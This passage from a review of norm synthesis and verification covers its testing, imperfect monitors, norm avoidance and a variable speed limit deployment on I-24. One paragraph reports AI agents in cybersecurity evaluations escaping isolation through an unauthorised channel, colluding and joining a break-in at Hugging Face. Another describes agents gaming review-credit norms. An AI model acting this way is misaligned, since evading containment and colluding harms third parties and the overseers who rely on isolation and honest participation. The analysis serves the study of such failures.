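Fitting the norm to some of the journeys and testing it on the rest, a common safeguard, would not reveal the mistake, because the late drivers in the test journeys also speed and read messages. The company could discover it by recording phone use as well. It could also apply the limit to a random half of its drivers, who would have as many collisions as the other half.

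The revised motorway norms of Dell'Anna and colleagues did as well on held-back journeys as on the journeys used to revise them. On new journeys with no norm in force, they were on average only nine percentage points more accurate than the original norms, and most of that gain came from the better norms. Median accuracy on the new journeys rose only from 61% to 62%, and a quarter of the revised norms classified at most 38% of journeys correctly. The drivers were not subject to the revised norms in either test, so the results cannot reveal a mistake like the delivery company's.

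### Norms that nobody breaks

Scores from a running system are useful because they come from agents subject to the norm. But IRON's necessity score changes only when an agent breaks the norm. If cars do so once in 10,000 encounters, a program that needs 20 violations has to observe about 200,000 encounters. It could get the evidence sooner by telling some cars to break the norm, but if half of all violations end in a collision, those 20 violations would cause about ten collisions.

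A norm may have no recorded violations because the fine deters everyone, because nobody wants to do what the norm forbids, or because drivers are unable to break it. In the motorway simulations, a very strict speed limit sometimes slowed obedient drivers so much that the resulting jam stopped everyone behind them from speeding. A harmful norm can therefore have no violations, and a program that drops norms for lack of evidence might remove the ones that deter best.

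A designer can test necessity more safely by removing the norm in a model or a simulator, comparing the road with similar roads that lack the norm, or counting near misses instead of collisions. Each method relies on an assumption. Counting near misses, for example, assumes that they have the same causes as collisions.

Evidence about compliance is easier to collect, but it takes a great deal to rule out rare failures. If drivers comply in *n* independent encounters and none ends in a collision, the highest collision rate *p* that is still plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

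(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 encounters without a collision, the true rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, a junction with 10,000 encounters a day would have 30 collisions daily.

### What the monitor cannot see

All these scores depend on being able to tell compliance from violation. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) addresses cases where the available monitor cannot do this. The paper describes a monitor by the yes-or-no questions it can answer about a state, then replaces the ideal norm with the closest one that the monitor can check perfectly.

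In their example, the speed limit on a stretch of road is 60 mph and cars travel at 60, 70 or 80 mph, but the camera can detect only whether a car is going faster than 70.

| Speed | Under the ideal norm | What the camera detects | Under the approximate norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | Lawful | Not above 70 | Lawful |
| 70 mph | Violation | Not above 70 | Lawful |
| 80 mph | Violation | Above 70 | Violation |

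The method guarantees that the authority never punishes anyone who obeyed the ideal norm, at the price of missing some violations. For a prohibition with condition *C*, prohibited states *P* and deadline *D*, the approximation is

(*C*⁻, *P*⁻, *D*⁺)

The minus sign limits a description to the cases in which the monitor is certain that it applies, and the plus sign extends it to every case in which it might apply. The norm therefore comes into force only when the monitor is sure that it should, and it expires as soon as the deadline may have passed. For an obligation, the approximation is (*C*⁻, *O*⁺, *D*⁻), so the monitor treats the obligation as fulfilled whenever the agent may have fulfilled it. Alechina, Dastani and Logan prove that any other norm with the same guarantee, checked by the same monitor, misses at least as many violations.

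The approximate norm is weaker than the ideal one, so its soundness needs a separate check. Drivers who know what the camera can detect may treat 70 mph as the real limit, and a proof that nobody crashes at 60 mph does not apply to them.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan also require the approximation to work in every model that fits the stated background facts, because a norm synthesised from a single model may exploit an accidental feature of that model. Suppose that, in one model, every car passes a certain petrol station just before entering the restricted stretch. A camera at the petrol station could then replace one at the entrance, but this would stop working if someone built a side road.

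Another option is to keep the norm and improve the monitor. In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Criado and Such (2015) have the monitor infer actions it did not observe. In their example, robots move between offices, cameras cover some of the corridors, and a norm forbids moving into an occupied office. Cameras record robot 1 leaving office *a* and, at the next step, robot 3 leaving the same office. The monitor has robot 3's starting position, office *e*, so it can infer that robot 3 must have moved into *a* while robot 1 was still there.

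Criado and Such simulated buildings with 3 to 500 offices and 2 to 250 robots, repeating each 100-step simulation 100 times. Considering every possible combination of unseen moves takes exponential time, so they used a faster approximation, which performed about as well in buildings small enough to compare the two. The table shows the percentage of violations that each monitor detected. In some cases the reconstructing monitor detected that a robot had broken the norm but could not identify which move broke it.

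| Corridors with cameras | Ordinary monitor | Reconstruction, move known | Reconstruction, move unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

With cameras in 40% of the corridors, reconstruction raises detection from 31% to 52%. If breaking the norm is worth €2,000 to an agent, the smallest fine that deters it drops from about €6,450 to €3,850, assuming the authority can fine every violation it detects. But the simulated robots moved at random. A robot that wanted to break the norm would choose corridors without cameras, so these detection rates are probably too high for self-interested agents.

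Missed violations also distort the norm's own scores. Suppose that cars break a norm in 200 of 1,000 encounters, half of those violations end in a collision, and compliance never does. A monitor that detects 31% of violations records the other 138 as compliance, along with their 69 collisions. The norm then appears to fail in 69 of 938 cases, or 7%, although it is perfectly effective.

The agents can also share the work of monitoring. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) describes a scheme in which an agent pays a token to post something and earns one by checking another agent's post. In a large enough system, the scheme can catch every accidental violation. When agents break norms on purpose, it can make the probability of a violation as small as the designer likes, but not zero.

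### Agents that respond to the norm

A norm is meant to change behaviour, so data from before its introduction describe agents that no longer behave the same way. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) discusses a scientific journal run for and by AI agents, in which an agent's operator has to earn credits by reviewing papers before submitting any. Records of voluntary reviewing might show that reviews catch many errors. But once reviews earn credits, agents have a reason to write superficial ones or to collude. The old records would then overstate how many errors reviews catch under the norm.

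Agents may also get around a norm without breaking it. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and compares it to reward hacking, in which a learning program collects its reward without doing what the designer wanted. Exceptions are an obvious way to do this. In the file-sharing system, VIPs may download without sharing, so an agent that could make itself a VIP would no longer have to share and would break no rule. Alcaraz's tests distinguish agents that bring about an exception themselves from those for which something else does. They also vary whether the agent could have reached its goal without the exception.

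Testing agents one at a time can miss practices that they develop as a group once they can communicate. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations were supposed to work in isolation. As Törnberg recounts, they found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

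A designer can look for some of these problems by changing the agents' incentives. With the two factories, the minimum fine of €2,000 leaves no margin for error, whereas a fine of €3,000 still deters dumping if the gain from it rises by up to 50%. The evolved rules for the public goods game failed such a test when contributing began to destroy value. But the test covers only the changes the designer thinks of, so it helps to have other people, or agents with hostile objectives, look for more.

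### Removing norms and introducing them gradually

To find out which norms matter, a designer can remove each in turn and see whether the results get worse. This fails when two norms are substitutable, like the left-hand and right-hand norms at LION's junction. The collisions might look like this:

| | Right-hand norm in force | Right-hand norm removed |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand norm in force | 0 per 100 encounters | 0 per 100 encounters |
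| Left-hand norm removed | 0 per 100 encounters | 40 per 100 encounters |

Removing either norm alone does no harm, so a careless designer might wrongly conclude that both can be dropped. Testing all four combinations, which statisticians call a *factorial design*, avoids this mistake, but the number of combinations doubles with each added norm. For ten norms, removing one at a time takes 11 tests, including one of the full set. Also removing every pair brings the total to 56, and the full factorial design takes 1,024.

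Törnberg argues that AI agents are unusually well suited to such experiments. A researcher can give copies of the same agents the same tasks and change only a rule, whereas two towns with different laws also differ in their people and history. Törnberg proposes measuring separately what the group achieves and whether it respects its limits, since one may improve while the other gets worse. Törnberg runs a journal of this kind, called MoltJournal, but reports no experiments yet. The results might hold for only one kind of agent, as the market experiments with different language models suggest. Experiments also cannot determine whether the objective is legitimate.

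On real roads, the authority can introduce a norm in stages. It might first record which drivers would have violated the norm, without telling anyone, and then put it into force on a few roads chosen at random. A bad norm then harms fewer people, and the other roads provide a comparison. The roads should be far enough apart that drivers do not switch from one to another.

Such trials can take a long time when the outcome is rare. The number of crashes in a year typically varies by about its square root. If a road has 100 crashes one year and 74 the next, the drop of 26 is about twice the variation expected by chance, √(100 + 74) ≈ 13. A proportionally similar drop, from 20 crashes to 15, could easily be due to chance.

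### From simulators to a real motorway

Most norm synthesis experiments use very simple worlds, such as a junction on a 20 × 20 grid or a 6 × 6 map with six language models. The motorway simulator used by Dell'Anna and colleagues is among the more realistic, with detailed models of how vehicles accelerate, overtake and keep their distance. But the same share of drivers obeyed every norm, whereas real drivers are more likely to ignore a limit that seems absurd. The program also received exact records and labels that were always correct, but real sensors make errors.

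The closest thing to a real deployment is on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, where a program sets variable speed limits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, trained the controllers in a traffic simulator and then used them directly on 17 miles of road with 67 controllers. The program cannot select speeds that the rules exclude, and further safeguards keep the posted limits within the state transport department's requirements. According to slides from Vanderbilt (2024), the limits are legally enforceable and the road carries 150,000 drivers a day.

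Each posted limit is a norm, since it prohibits driving faster than a certain speed at a certain place and time. But the program chooses only the speed. People had already decided to use speed limits and where to apply them, much as Montes and Sierra decided to have a tax and left the rate to an optimiser.

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) compares the program with an earlier algorithm on the same motorway. The new program was 14% more accurate at warning drivers of slow traffic ahead and took 75% less time to respond to unexpected congestion. Preliminary data also show a 26% lower crash rate and a 50% lower rate of secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash.

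The first two results concern how well the signs respond to traffic, while the crash rates are closer to the real objective. None of the four results measures how many drivers obeyed the signs. The crash rates may also be confounded, because Tennessee's AI traffic management system combines variable speed limits with lane control signs, message boards, new cameras and better traffic signals (US Department of Transportation, 2026). If several of these were introduced on a road at about the same time, comparing crashes before and after could not separate their effects.

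It is also hard to judge how well the simulator predicted what happened on the road. *A Variable Speed Limit (VSL) System Using an AI-Based Algorithm on I-24* (US Department of Transportation, 2024) reports a 32.7% reduction in speed variation in simulation, with little effect on delays. The four field results do not include speed variation, so neither set of figures can be used to confirm the other.

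### Which check finds which failure

| Check | Failures it can reveal | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Collisions despite compliance, unneeded norms and blocked goals, all within the model | Errors in the model; more disobedience than the designer allowed for |
| Conflict detection | Norms that agents cannot obey together | Consistent norms that achieve nothing; conflicts among three or more norms, if the method compares only pairs |
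| Norm approximation | Violations that the monitor cannot detect | An approximate norm too weak to secure the objective |
| Held-back traces from the same system | Norms that fit by chance | Confounders; changes in behaviour |
| Traces recorded under other norms | Norms that fit only the behaviour under the old norms | Harm or failure once the new norm is in force |
| Run-time scores | Collisions despite compliance; harmless violations | Whether a norm that nobody breaks is needed; violations that the monitor misses |
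| Changed incentives | Norms that work only for particular costs and rewards | Changes that nobody thought to test |
| Hostile testing | Loopholes, norm avoidance and collusion | Tricks that the testers did not find |
| Removing one norm at a time | Norms that add nothing to the others | Two norms that can replace each other |
| Factorial design | Norms that replace or undermine each other | Different effects on other kinds of agent |
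| Staged introduction at random sites | Confounders and early changes in behaviour | Rare disasters; slow adaptation; an objective that was wrong from the start |
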